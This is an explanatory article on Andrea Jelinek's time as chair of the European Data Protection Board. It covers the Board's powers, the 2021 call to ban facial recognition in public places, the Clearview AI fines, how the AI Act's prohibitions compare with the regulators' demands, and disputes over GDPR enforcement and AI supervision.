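# Andrea Jelinek on data protection, the EU AI Act and the ChatGPT task force

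## Who Andrea Jelinek is and what the European Data Protection Board can do

Andrea Jelinek is an Austrian lawyer who headed the Datenschutzbehörde, Austria's data protection authority, from January 2014 to September 2023. From May 2018 to May 2023 she was also the first chair of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, or the Board), where the EU's privacy regulators agree on how to interpret the law. While she was chair, the European Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and OpenAI released ChatGPT. In 2021 the Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the official who oversees the EU's own institutions, responded to the proposal by jointly calling for a ban on facial recognition in public places. In April 2023 the Board set up a task force in response to ChatGPT.

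Jelinek's views on AI mattered mainly because she chaired the European Data Protection Board, but that office carries limited personal power. The chair speaks for about thirty regulators, has one vote like the other voting members, and cannot fine anybody. A position on AI with Jelinek's name on it may therefore be her own opinion, a text she signed as chair, or a joint decision by the members, and these carry quite different weight.

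### From the interior ministry to Brussels

Jelinek worked for Austria's interior ministry and the police before moving into data protection. After a doctorate in law, some years as a trainee lawyer and a post at the Austrian Rectors' Conference, she joined the Federal Ministry of the Interior in 1993. Her official CV, the EDPB's *Dr. Andrea Jelinek*, lists her fields there as the European Convention on Human Rights, constitutional law, the law on policing, and aliens and asylum law. In 2003 she became the first woman in Vienna to head a police commissioner's office, in the city's third district, according to Privacy Conference 2018's *Andrea Jelinek*. In October 2010 she temporarily took over the Vienna foreign police, which deals with foreign nationals, and in 2011 she returned to the district. European Forum Alpbach's *Mag. Dr. Andrea Jelinek* reports that she also served as an ad hoc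 Austrian judge at the European Court of Human Rights and co-edited a legal commentary on the EU's new data protection law in 2016.

Jelinek had spent two decades in the ministry and the police before she became a privacy regulator. She had run a police district, and she was chair when the Board later objected to facial recognition by police.

In February 2018 Jelinek replaced Isabelle Falque-Pierrotin of France as chair of the Article 29 Working Party, the Board's advisory predecessor, as Daily Research News Online's *Austrian Privacy Chief Takes Key GDPR Role* (2018) reported. She had three months to prepare the handover, and when the Board replaced the Working Party in May, she became chair of the new body. Near the end of her term she gave a podcast interview to the news site Euractiv. *Jelinek reflects on time as EDPB chair*, a summary by the International Association of Privacy Professionals,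 mentions two pieces of unfinished business from the interview: a unified approach to enforcement among the national authorities, and the data protection problems that AI would bring.

Anu Talus, head of the Finnish authority, succeeded Jelinek as chair on 25 May 2023 with 19 of 27 votes, according to Agence Europe's *Ana Talus elected Chair of European Data Protection Board* (2023). The law allowed Jelinek a second five-year term, but a chair's term ends when they leave their national authority. She retired from the Austrian authority at the end of September 2023, according to the Bundeskanzleramt, Austria's federal chancellery, so a second term would have lasted about four months. Matthias Schmidl, her deputy since 2014, became head of the Austrian authority on 1 January 2024 for a five-year term, according to the Datenschutzbehörde's *Newsletter 1/2024* (2024). Jelinek appears to have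 held no public office and made no public statement on AI since then. The latest talk on her speaker page, IAPP's *Andrea Jelinek*, dates from 2023.

### The two laws

Most of the Board's work concerns the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016), which has applied since 25 May 2018. It defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, and processing as almost anything done with that information, from collecting it to erasing it. These definitions predate chatbots but are broad enough to cover them. If a company copies web pages to train a model and those pages name living people, it is processing personal data.

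The controller is whoever decides why and how to process personal data, and is responsible for that processing. A controller needs one of six legal bases to process data. Consent is the best known. Another, legitimate interest, allows processing without consent unless the rights of the people concerned outweigh the controller's interest. The rules are stricter for biometric data used to identify someone uniquely, such as a face scan matched against a database. The GDPR prohibits processing this data unless a listed exception applies, such as explicit consent.

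The national data protection authorities are responsible for enforcing the GDPR, and they may not take instructions from anyone. They can demand information, enter premises, order a controller to change its practices, and ban processing temporarily or permanently. They can also impose fines for breaches of the basic principles, up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Jelinek had these powers in Austria as head of the Datenschutzbehörde, but not as chair of the Board.

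When the police and other authorities prevent, investigate or prosecute crime, they fall under the Law Enforcement Directive instead of the GDPR. The EU passed this separate law in 2016, and it takes effect through national legislation. A supermarket that scans faces at the door falls under the GDPR, but a police force that runs the same software over camera footage to find a suspect falls under the Directive. The Board can issue guidelines and opinions under both laws, but it can make binding decisions only under the GDPR.

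### Who sits on the Board and how it votes

The Board consists of the head of one data protection authority from each of the 27 member states, plus the EDPS. Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, which apply the GDPR through the European Economic Area, also send their regulators, who may speak on every item but may not vote or stand for chair. The European Commission attends without a vote.

Under the EDPB's *Rules of Procedure* (2022), as amended in April of that year, members should seek consensus before voting. If they vote, a decision needs a simple majority of everyone entitled to vote, which is 15 of 28 votes. Absent members count toward the total, so a regulator's absence has the same effect as a no vote unless it has passed its vote to a colleague. A meeting needs at least half of the voting members, and a tie defeats the proposal.

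The members do much of their work before a vote. One authority acts as rapporteur and drafts the text with an expert subgroup and the secretariat, which the EDPS provides. The minutes of the June 2026 plenary (EDPB, 2026) record a typical case. A rapporteur asked for a mandate to write answers to frequent questions connected with the Data Act, another EU law. The members discussed the request, agreed that the part on cooperation between authorities should contain only what the general public needs, and adopted the mandate unanimously. The resulting document is a compromise, and it is hard to trace any sentence to one person. The rules provide for minutes with the numerical result of a vote, which does not show how each member voted.

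### What the chair can decide

The members elect the chair by secret ballot for a five-year term, renewable once. They can also remove the chair by a simple majority vote if a third of them propose it and give reasons.

Between those two votes, the chair has influence over procedure. She convenes the meetings and directs the secretariat, which takes instructions only from her. She also prepares the draft agenda with her two deputies, though members can change it by majority. She can call an extraordinary meeting or put an urgent text to a written vote, but three members can stop the written vote and send the matter to the next plenary. Like each national authority and the Commission, she can ask the Board for a formal opinion on a general question.

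She can decide almost nothing of substance alone. Under the EDPB's rules, the chair "shall act according to a mandate of the Board" when representing it, and must tell the members about planned outside engagements and report back on them. The chair's vote counts for more than another member's only when the Board is deadlocked at the last stage of a dispute between authorities.

Jelinek's signature on a Board document therefore proves that the Board adopted it, but doesn't show how much of it she agreed with. Her interviews are good evidence of what she thought, but they don't commit any authority to anything. Quotations in the Board's press releases fall between the two, because the chair is presenting in her own words a position that the members have already adopted.

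### Guidelines, opinions and binding decisions

The Board's documents look much alike and have very different legal force.

Guidelines explain how the authorities understand a provision of the law. They do not bind companies or courts, but a company that ignores them takes a risk, because the regulators who wrote them will also examine its conduct. The Board often puts drafts out for public comment. Digital Watch's *EDPB adopts scientific research data guidelines and Europrivacy opinions* reported that the Board's 2026 draft guidelines on personal data in scientific research were open for consultation until 25 June.

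The Board also advises the EU's legislators on draft laws by issuing opinions. When a proposal matters particularly for data protection, the Commission can consult both the Board and the EDPS, which then write a joint opinion. This procedure is set out in Article 42 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/1725* (2018), the data protection law for the EU's own institutions. The call to ban facial recognition in public places appeared in one such opinion, Joint Opinion 5/2021. Parliament and the member states' governments may follow the advice, use parts of it or disregard it. The Board continues to give such advice under Talus. In the foreword to the annual report for 2025, published by the EDPB (2026), Talus promised joint opinions on plans to simplify the GDPR and insisted that simplification must not become deregulation. Members of the European Parliament have tabled more than 1,000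 amendments to those plans, according to the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*.

Under the GDPR, the Board also gives opinions to national regulators. A national authority must obtain one before it takes certain measures, such as approving standard contract clauses, and must then take "utmost account" of it. If the authority refuses to follow the opinion, the Board can make a binding decision. Any authority can also request an opinion on a question of general application. The Dutch, Norwegian and Hamburg regulators did so over large platforms that make users choose between consenting to the use of their data and paying. The Datenschutzbehörde (2024) reported the Board's answer that April. The Board has eight weeks to reply, and can take six more if the subject is complex.

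The Board issues binding decisions to settle disputes between authorities over a particular case. Two thirds of the members must approve a decision within a month, or within two if the case is complex. The EDPS votes only where the issue corresponds to a rule for the EU institutions, so the usual threshold is 18 of 27. If the members cannot reach it, a simple majority is enough in the following two weeks, and in that vote the chair breaks a tie. The Board instructs the national authority rather than the company, and the authority has one month to issue its own final decision on that basis, including any fine.

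This list does not include task forces. The GDPR asks the Board to promote cooperation and information sharing among authorities, and a task force is one way to do that. A task force cannot investigate or issue orders, but its members keep the powers they have in their own countries.

### The one-stop-shop

The location of a company's offices largely determines which authority may act against it. Under the one-stop-shop rule, a company that operates across borders and has an establishment in the EU deals mainly with one lead authority, in the country of its main establishment. The main establishment is normally the company's central administration in the EU. If another EU office makes the decisions about personal data and has the power to have them implemented, that office counts instead.

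A user in Vienna might complain to the Austrian authority about a social network that has its European headquarters in Dublin and users in every member state. Austria cannot simply open its own case and fine the company, because the Irish Data Protection Commission leads the investigation. It drafts a decision and sends it to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to raise a "relevant and reasoned objection". If nobody objects, the draft binds them all. If Austria objects and Ireland accepts the point, Ireland revises the draft and the others get two more weeks. If Ireland rejects the objection, the dispute goes to the Board for a binding decision.

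The GDPR gives Austria two ways around this. It can handle a case that concerns only an establishment in Austria or substantially affects only people there, unless Ireland decides within three weeks to take the case over. In exceptional circumstances, when people's rights need urgent protection, it can also impose provisional measures on Austrian territory for up to three months. Otherwise it has to wait for Ireland, and such delays became one of the main complaints about GDPR enforcement during Jelinek's term. A new regulation on procedure in cross-border cases, which the Council approved in November 2025, will apply from April 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert.

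The GDPR also applies to a company that runs a similar service from California and has no office in the EU, because it offers the service to people in the Union. But without an EU establishment, the company has no lead authority, and every national authority is competent on its own territory. Austria, Italy, France and the other member states can each investigate immediately. One may ban the service while another sees no problem, and the company has to answer each of them separately. The Board's usual way of settling disagreements does not help, because it starts from an objection to a lead authority's draft decision, and here there is no lead authority to write one.

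OpenAI had no main establishment in the EU when Europeans began using ChatGPT. Once a company opens one in a member state, the data protection authority there takes the lead for its cross-border processing.

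## The call to ban facial recognition in public places

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021 and the next day asked the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor for a joint opinion. They adopted *Joint Opinion 5/2021* on 18 June, and Jelinek and Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the Supervisor, signed it. The opinion advised the EU's legislators, and the regulators called it "a preliminary analysis". Much of it concerns supervision and certification. The call for a ban takes up part of a nine-paragraph passage on prohibited uses.

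The Commission wanted to stop police from using remote biometric identification in public places in "real time", with exceptions for finding victims, preventing serious threats and tracing suspects. Police could still have run the same search on recordings, and private companies could have used the technology under conditions. The Board and the EDPS asked for a much broader ban on any automated recognition of human features, such as faces, gait, fingerprints, DNA, voice and keystrokes, in publicly accessible spaces "in any context".

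Jelinek and Wiewiórowski defended this position in a joint statement in the EDPB and EDPS's *EDPB & EDPS call for ban on use of AI* (2021). They said that remote biometric identification in public "means the end of anonymity in those places" and that a general ban was "the necessary starting point". This is the strongest language on AI that carries Jelinek's name, but she shared the statement with Wiewiórowski, and both were presenting a text that the Board had already adopted.

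### The argument for a ban

The regulators began with the number of people affected. Remote identification scans everyone who passes in order to find a few people, and they gave the example of passengers in airports and train stations. In a hypothetical case, 100,000 people walk through a station in a day, ten of them are on a police watchlist, and the software wrongly matches one in every 1,000 innocent people. The police get about 100 false alarms. Even if the software also recognises nine of the ten wanted people, more than 90% of the alarms are wrong. If the software makes a tenth as many false matches, there are about ten false alarms, roughly as many as correct ones. But it still scans 10,000 people for each person on the watchlist, and the regulators objected to the scanning itself, so greater accuracy would address only part of their objection.

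They also argued that nobody had worked out how to inform the people scanned. A camera can scan passers-by without their cooperation, and people who don't know that anyone has their data cannot ask to see it or have it deleted. A sign at the station entrance would help, but commuters' only real alternative would be to travel some other way.

People reasonably expect to be anonymous in a crowd, and the regulators also thought that losing this anonymity would discourage them from speaking, assembling, joining groups and moving around freely. They called the effect severe and irreversible, but cited no study to support this prediction about behaviour.

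These three points count against live identification by police, which the Commission already proposed to restrict. The regulators needed further arguments to extend the ban to recordings and private companies, and to remove the exceptions:

- Delay does not make identification harmless. If police can identify protesters from a recording the next day, people may stay away from the protest just as they would if the cameras worked live. The proposal also failed to define the "significant delay" that separated the two, although a system can identify thousands of people within a few hours.
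- A private security firm that identifies people threatens the same rights as the police do.
- The exceptions would not keep the technology rare. The number of suspects will almost always be high enough to justify running the system continuously.

The last of these is a prediction about how police and courts would behave, and it could prove wrong if judges are strict. But it points to a weakness in the Commission's approach, which limits the reasons for switching the cameras on to a list of serious crimes. In a large city, one of those reasons may exist every day.

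The EDPB and EDPS said they could not see how the practice would ever meet the legal tests of necessity and proportionality. They also wanted the ban to cover large-scale remote identification online.

### The other bans

The same passage called for four more prohibitions. One would ban biometric categorisation, which means using people's faces or other bodily traits to sort them by ethnicity, gender, political or sexual orientation, or another ground of discrimination. Another would ban inferring people's emotions, except for specified health or research purposes.

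The regulators also opposed all social scoring, which rates people on their behaviour or characteristics. The Commission's ban covered only public authorities and those acting for them, and the regulators pointed out that social media and cloud companies hold enough data to do the same. Finally, they wanted to stop police from using AI to predict whether an individual would offend or reoffend. They based this on human dignity, arguing that people are treated as objects when a computer classifies their future behaviour regardless of what they then choose to do.

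### Guidelines for the police

Eleven months later the Board published a draft of its *Guidelines 05/2022 on the use of facial recognition technology* (2022), which explains to police and lawmakers what the existing law allows. The draft distinguishes two uses. One-to-one checking compares a face with a single stored template, a digital representation of facial features. An airport gate does this when it compares a traveller's face with their passport photograph. One-to-many search compares a face with a whole database to find out who someone is. Both produce a probability, and the software reports a match when that probability passes a threshold set by its developer or user.

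Under the Law Enforcement Directive, police may process biometric data only where "strictly necessary". The Board set out what this requires:

- A national law has to describe the particular use and its conditions. Copying the Directive's general wording into national law is not enough.
- The use must serve a legitimate aim, such as fighting serious crime, and be suited to achieving it.
- It must be indispensable, which rules out general or systematic processing.
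- The intrusion must be proportionate to the aim. It becomes harder to justify as more uninvolved people are affected.

Two hypothetical cases in the annex, both about police searching recordings after a crime, show how much the Board's assessment depends on the details. In the first, police investigate riots around a demonstration by collecting thousands of files from transport cameras, the media and members of the public. They make a template of every face and keep all the templates until the investigations end. The Board found this disproportionate, even if a specific law allowed it, because the database would include data on many people who had only marched or walked past.

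In the second case, an officer selects images of a suspect in a serious crime, and a few forensic specialists compare them with an existing police database of suspects and convicts. They don't keep the templates, and a person checks each result. The Board thought this could be lawful. It is close to what police usually do. Kuhlmann found in *Government use of facial recognition technologies under European law* that police forces in the EU have mainly used facial recognition to match a suspect's photograph.

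One respondent to the public consultation argued in *Comments on the draft Guidelines 05/2022 of the European Data Protection Board* that the Board had no authority to issue such guidelines. That objection is weak because Article 51 of the Directive gives the Board the task of issuing guidelines on how to apply the Directive.

Jelinek's comment on the draft was milder than the joint statement of 2021. In the press release, reprinted in Verlag Dr. Otto Schmidt's *EDPD adopts guidelines on the use of facial recognition technology* (2022), she acknowledged benefits such as "the swift identification of suspects of serious crimes", but said the technology had to be necessary and proportionate and posed serious risks to rights. She did not mention a ban in that quotation, but the Board repeated its call for one elsewhere in the release. It did so again when it announced the final guidelines on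 17 May 2023, eight days before Jelinek's term ended (EDPB, 2023). The final text closely resembles the draft, according to Biometric Update's *EU data watchdog publishes guidelines on facial recognition in policing*.

The guidelines on lawful use are mostly compatible with the opinion's call for a ban, because they interpret existing law, whereas the opinion asked for a new one. The guidelines also cover uses that few people want to ban, such as passport gates. The two documents agree on live identification. The annex describes police in a van who compare everyone in a shopping area with a watchlist, and the Board concluded that this fails the existing test. It remarked that taking every passer-by's fingerprints would be clearly disproportionate too. An explicit ban would still have been useful, because the guidelines are not binding.

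The forensic case is harder to reconcile with the opinion because it involves automated recognition of a face filmed in a public place, which the 2021 wording would have prohibited "in any context". By 2022 the Board was calling for a ban on "remote biometric identification" and accepting that some searches of recordings could be lawful. It did not say it had changed its position, but in practice it was defending a narrower ban than it had first requested.

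### Clearview AI

In the 2022 guidelines, the Board also called for a ban on police use of databases of faces collected indiscriminately from the internet. The 2021 list of bans had not spelled this out. The best-known company that builds such databases is Clearview AI, from the United States.

Its software copies photographs from websites and social networks, a practice known as scraping. It makes a template of each face and stores it with a link to the page where the photograph appeared. When a police officer uploads a picture of an unknown person, the software returns the closest matches with their links, which may reveal the person's name. People can end up in the database because a friend posted a picture of them, and they usually don't know they are in it.

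Members of the European Parliament asked the Board about Clearview in 2020. In its reply of 10 June that year, the Board doubted that any EU or national law gave police a legal basis for using the service, and thought that using it would probably break EU data protection law. The guidelines reached the same conclusion about a fictional app of this kind. The Board also rejected the likely defence that people had made the data public themselves, because someone who posts a photograph has not published a biometric template of their face.

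Clearview has no establishment in the EU, so each national regulator could act alone. Italy, Greece and France each fined the company €20 million in 2022. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had not complied, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. These fines total about €96 million, and there is no sign that Clearview has paid any of it. *Guidelines highlight challenges of facial recognition technology as Clearview AI fined* (2022) reported that the British regulator also fined the company, in the same month that the Board published its draft guidelines. Clearview challenged that fine in court and won in 2023, but a higher tribunal ruled in October 2025 that the regulator did have jurisdiction.

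In May 2023, Jelinek's own authority in Vienna ruled against Clearview on a complaint from a man whose face was in the database. Noyb, an Austrian privacy group, supported him. The authority found the processing unlawful and ordered Clearview to delete the man's data and appoint a representative in the EU, but it imposed no fine. Jelinek had chaired the Board when it warned police about Clearview, but her authority's decision was milder than those in Rome, Athens and Paris.

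In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers because the regulators' fines had had little effect. Members of the German party Die Linke made a similar criticism in a March 2026 motion to the Bundestag, *Für öffentliche Räume ohne automatisierte biometrische Erkennungssysteme* (Vogtschmidt, Bünger et al., 2026). They called the spread of face search tools a serious failure by the supervisory authorities and noted that the US immigration agency ICE was using Clearview. The regulators have ruled that the database breaks EU law but have not made the company dismantle it.

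### The case for police exceptions

Live facial recognition can search a crowd for one face faster than officers can. The Commission defended its exceptions by arguing that finding a missing child or stopping a terrorist attack could be important enough to outweigh the risks of live identification, provided that the use was strictly necessary.

Elizabeth Denham, then the UK's information commissioner, rejected a general ban for another reason. She wrote that it was not her role "to endorse or ban a technology", as Computer Weekly's *EU regulators call for ban on biometrics in public spaces* reported. She was still "deeply concerned" about live facial recognition, and none of the organisations her office had investigated could fully justify using it. She wanted each organisation to prove that its use was fair, necessary and proportionate, and that less intrusive methods would not work. Her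 worries were similar to the Board's, but she believed case-by-case rules could control the technology.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, suggested that a ban could reduce protection against biometric surveillance if it had exceptions, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition in Europe*. Police who previously had to show strict necessity under the Directive might treat the exceptions as a list of permitted uses.

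In July 2021 *EU privacy regulators and Parliament demand AI and biometrics red lines*, published by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, argued that the Commission had added so many caveats that its ban could "scarcely be called a prohibition". EDRi wanted a permanent ban. The European Parliament's civil liberties committee took a position in between, proposing a moratorium on police use of facial recognition that could become permanent if the police failed to show that they could use it lawfully.

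Missing children are the hardest case for supporters of a full ban. The Board accepts in its guidelines that an officer may check a child who may have been abducted against a database of missing children. This can help find missing children without scanning a crowd, but only after someone has noticed the child. If nobody has, a full ban removes whatever chance cameras had of finding the child. The Board's answer has to be that this chance does not justify scanning everybody else.

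### What the AI Act bans

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. The prohibitions in Article 5, which go further than the Commission had proposed, have applied since 2 February 2025. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) mentions the Board, the EDPS and campaign groups such as EDRi and Access Now among those involved in the debate. So many organisations wanted similar changes that nobody can attribute a particular clause to the joint opinion. The comparison below draws on summaries from the European Commission and from Sorena's *EU AI Act Article 5*.

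| What the Board and the EDPS wanted to ban | What Article 5 bans |
|---|---|
| All automated recognition of human features in public places | Live identification by police, with three exceptions |
| Large-scale remote identification online | Untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet or CCTV to build facial recognition databases |
| Biometric categorisation by ethnicity, gender, political or sexual orientation, or other grounds of discrimination | Biometric categorisation to infer race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, or sexual orientation |
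| Emotion inference, except for health or research | Emotion recognition at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons |
| All social scoring | Social scoring that leads to harmful or disproportionate treatment |
| Predicting whether an individual will offend | Predictions based only on profiling or personality traits |

The AI Act met each of the regulators' demands only in part. It came closest on social scoring, where the ban now covers private companies, and on categorisation, although the list of banned categories omits gender. A shop may still use emotion recognition on its customers' faces if it complies with the GDPR and the Act's other rules.

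They got the least on their main demand. SAIG's guide to Article 5 lists the exceptions that let police use live identification: to search for missing people and victims of serious crimes, to prevent a specific and serious threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to locate people suspected of an offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years. Police also need a national law that permits the practice and authorisation from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency, they can request the authorisation up to 24 hours later. These safeguards are stricter than Vogtschmidt and colleagues suggested when they wrote that mere suspicion of a crime was enough.

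Their criticism of the rules on recordings is stronger. Article 5 does not prohibit delayed identification, which the Act classifies as high-risk. Police need no authorisation when they search recordings to identify a suspect for the first time, and the boundary between "real-time" and delayed identification remains unclear. The Bundestag's research service found that the scraping ban covers only faces and does not apply to databases built for a targeted investigation or built without AI. The Act also does not apply to national security or defence.

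In summer 2025 Frankfurt introduced live facial recognition around its main station, the first regular use of the technology in Germany. Vogtschmidt and colleagues asked the German government to ban the practice in Germany and to seek an EU-wide moratorium during the negotiations on amending the Act. One of their arguments, which Austria's government had also made when the EU adopted the Act, was that rules on police surveillance do not belong in a law that regulates a market.

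The amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), became law in July without a moratorium. It added two prohibitions to Article 5, on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material and on those that produce intimate images of people without their consent, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) said in July that they would apply from 2 December 2026. Neither concerns biometric identification. The amendment matters more for recordings, because it postponed the duties for this group of high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Until then, the main rules for police who search recordings for a face are the Law Enforcement Directive and the national laws based on it, as they were when Jelinek signed the opinion.

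## Who should supervise AI, and the record of GDPR enforcement

The Commission's proposal let each member state choose its own AI supervisor. In *Joint Opinion 5/2021*, the EDPB and EDPS asked for bans, but they also wanted every state to choose its data protection authority as the supervisor. Jelinek signed the opinion as EDPB chair. The regulators were asking for more power for themselves, so it is fair to examine how they had enforced the GDPR.

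### The system the regulators wanted

The Commission had not required the new national supervisors to be independent, and it wanted reports from them on some of their work. The EDPB and the EDPS said these supervisors must be "completely independent". They made a similar objection to the proposed European AI Board, which was meant to keep national practice consistent. The Commission would have chaired the board and could have vetoed its rules of procedure. The EDPB and the EDPS wanted the board to be free of political influence, to act on its own initiative and to propose changes to the list of high-risk AI systems.

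They also wanted companies and the people affected to have a single point of contact for each AI system. If a company was active in more than half of the member states, the AI Board could choose which national authority would be responsible, so a company with its headquarters in Dublin might have been assigned to the French or Polish authority. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop, the location of the company's main establishment determines the lead authority.

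The Commission wanted to let most makers of high-risk systems assess their own products before putting them on sale. The EDPB and the EDPS wanted an outside body to do this as a general rule, because nobody yet fully understood the risks. They acknowledged that the GDPR does not require outside assessment of high-risk data processing.

They also wanted AI systems to comply with data protection law before they could carry the CE mark, the label that shows a product meets EU rules, and they wanted an outside auditor to check compliance. Otherwise a system could carry the mark and still be used in ways that break the GDPR.

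This last demand is hard to carry out. The regulators themselves pointed out that the controller is usually the user of an AI system, and that its maker cannot foresee every use. An auditor can check whether facial recognition software is able to delete data on request, but not whether a shop that buys it next year will have a legal basis for scanning its customers. The regulators therefore proposed a first risk assessment by the maker and a second, more specific one by the user, though even then the CE mark could only have shown that lawful use was possible.

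### Privacy regulators or product inspectors

The EDPB and the EDPS gave three main reasons for choosing data protection authorities to supervise the AI Act. The authorities already enforced the GDPR against AI systems that process personal data, so they had some understanding of the technology and experience in assessing risks to people's rights. The two laws would also overlap for most of the systems covered by the Act. If a bank uses AI to decide who gets a loan, the data protection authority can examine it under the GDPR even if another regulator supervises the AI Act. The bank would also have to deal with two regulators, which may disagree.

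The third reason was constitutional. Article 16 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires independent authorities to oversee compliance with data protection rules, and the Commission had based part of its proposal on that article. That part consisted mainly of the restrictions on live biometric identification by police, while most of the proposal rested on Article 114, which concerns the internal market. The treaty argument is therefore strong for police use of biometric identification but has little bearing on who should inspect an AI system in a factory.

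The case for other regulators is that the AI Act is largely a product safety law. Market surveillance authorities inspect goods and take dangerous ones off the market. AI that controls a machine can injure somebody without processing any personal data, and a machinery inspector is better placed to notice the fault. The EDPB and the EDPS recognised part of this problem when they said it was unclear how the EDPS could carry out the physical and laboratory checks that EU law expects of market surveillance authorities. They did not raise the same doubt about the national authorities.

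Matthias Schmidl, Jelinek's successor in Vienna, did so five years later. He wrote in a newsletter from the Datenschutzbehörde (2026) that market surveillance is completely different from protecting fundamental rights, and that the new role would fundamentally change his authority's work. His point weakens the claim about existing expertise, especially for products. It matters less for AI used to assess people, such as software that ranks job applicants, where the main questions concern discrimination and the use of personal data.

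### Slow cases and the Irish bottleneck

The regulators had also argued that putting them in charge would make enforcement more consistent across the EU. But by 2021 critics were calling their record on cross-border GDPR cases a failure. Most of the criticism concerned Ireland, where Google, Meta, Apple and TikTok have their European headquarters. In September 2021 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, reported that 98% of the 164 major cross-border cases referred to Ireland remained unresolved. The group counted draft decisions, so the figure leaves out complaints that Ireland had settled amicably, but it shows how rarely large cases reached the other regulators.

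One of the slow cases began in Austria. On 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR started to apply, the privacy group noyb complained on behalf of an Austrian user that Facebook was forcing people to accept personalised advertising. Ireland took over the case and sent the other authorities a draft decision in October 2021, more than 40 months after the complaint. In the draft, Ireland accepted that Facebook could in principle rely on its contract with users instead of their consent. Other authorities objected, and in December 2022 the Board rejected that legal basis. The next month, Ireland announced a €210 million fine for Facebook.

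The Board changed the outcome of this case, but only after four and a half years. The other authorities could not object until Ireland produced a draft, and neither Jelinek nor the Board could set a deadline for that draft.

Some officials therefore wanted to move the largest cases to an EU body. Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the Commission, warned in December 2021 that if the authorities could not show that enforcement worked, the system would have to become more centralised. Wiewiórowski, who had signed the joint opinion with Jelinek, argued in June 2022 that enforcement would eventually have to become pan-European. A central body would not depend on the budget or priorities of the country where a company has its headquarters, but it would need new legislation and would take important cases away from the national authorities.

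### Jelinek's defence of the system

The Board preferred to improve cooperation under the existing law. At a meeting in Vienna in April 2022, its members agreed to select cross-border cases of strategic importance and handle them on a fixed timetable. They also promised to share information earlier and use joint investigations more often. The statement was a collective commitment and gave Jelinek no new power over a slow authority.

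The members also agreed to list the differences in national procedure that EU law should remove, and the Board sent the list to the Commission that October. The GDPR gives every authority similar powers but leaves much of the procedure to national law. Authorities may have different rules on when to accept a complaint, who may see the file and how long an investigation can take, so one authority can delay the others even when it follows its own law correctly.

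The Board's binding decisions are the best evidence in Jelinek's favour. In December 2020 Ireland proposed a fine of up to €50 million for WhatsApp, and in 2021, after the Board intervened, it imposed €225 million. In May 2023, three days before Jelinek's term ended, Ireland announced a fine of €1.2 billion against Meta for transferring Europeans' data to the United States. Ireland had proposed no fine in that case, but the Board instructed it to impose one. The other regulators could therefore overrule a lead authority they considered too lenient.

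In her last interviews as chair, Jelinek returned to procedure, discussing the one-stop-shop and the harmonisation of national procedural law with Global Data Review, a trade publication. Harmonisation also came up in her Euractiv podcast. Global Data Review's *EDPB and European Commission officials defend the GDPR* (2023) reported that she and Olivier Micol of the Commission rejected the criticism that the law had failed, and argued that support from the Board and the Commission had allowed it to work as intended.

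That reasonably describes the cases that reached the Board, but it does not address the complaint about the years before a draft decision, where procedural reform was most needed. In Dachwitz's *Beim Datenschutz ist Deutschland inzwischen dem Silicon Valley näher* (2025), an interview for the news site netzpolitik.org, Max Schrems, the founder of noyb, explained why he no longer places his hopes in the supervisory authorities. He wants to reform the GDPR so that it places fewer demands on small companies and regulates the big data companies more strictly.

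The EU has since acted on the request for common procedure. The Commission proposed a regulation in July 2023, six weeks after Jelinek left the chair, and it will apply from 2 April 2027. It sets common requirements for complaints, gives the parties clearer rights to be heard and lets authorities resolve simple cases early. Under the regulation, an investigation should normally take no more than 15 months, or 12 under a simplified procedure, and authorities can add 12 months in the most complex cases. Ireland's 40 months on the Facebook complaint would have exceeded even the extended limit of 27 months.

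The new regulation keeps the one-stop-shop and creates no central enforcer, so Ireland will still lead most of the large cases. The regulation is much closer to what the Board requested under Jelinek than to what Jourová and Wiewiórowski suggested.

### What the AI Act took from the design

The AI Act did not make data protection authorities the general supervisors of AI. Under Article 70, member states can give the job to any kind of public body, including a competition, cybersecurity or data protection authority, as Future of Life Institute's *The AI Act* explains. These bodies must act independently, impartially and without bias. This has allowed Hungary to appoint its minister for enterprise development, which falls far short of the complete independence the EDPB and the EDPS had demanded.

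Data protection authorities did better on sensitive public uses. For high-risk systems used in law enforcement, migration and border control, justice and democratic processes, Article 74(8) requires states to appoint either a data protection authority or another body that meets the Law Enforcement Directive's conditions for supervisors, which include independence. This roughly follows the treaty argument, because it requires stronger independence where the state uses AI on people. In a later recommendation, quoted in gdpr.blog.hu's *Responsible authorities for the enforcement of the AI Act on national level* (2024), the Board asked states to choose data protection authorities for these systems and to consider them for others. By then Jelinek had left, and the Board was asking for less than in 2021.

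Article 77 of the AI Act gives a smaller role to bodies that protect fundamental rights, including data protection authorities. These bodies can obtain documents about AI systems and ask a market surveillance authority to organise a technical test.

Under Article 65, the AI Board consists of one representative from each member state, and one of them chairs it, not the Commission. According to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study of national plans up to July 2025, the EDPS and the Commission's AI Office attend as observers. The change reduced the Commission's influence but put governments in charge, not the independent authorities the regulators had wanted.

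The demands on certification were mostly not met. Among the stand-alone high-risk uses listed in the Act, only biometric systems may need an outside assessment, depending on the circumstances. AI in products such as medical devices needs one if existing product law requires one for the product. A maker whose system processes personal data must state in its declaration of conformity that the system complies with data protection law. The EDPB and the EDPS had wanted an outside auditor to verify this.

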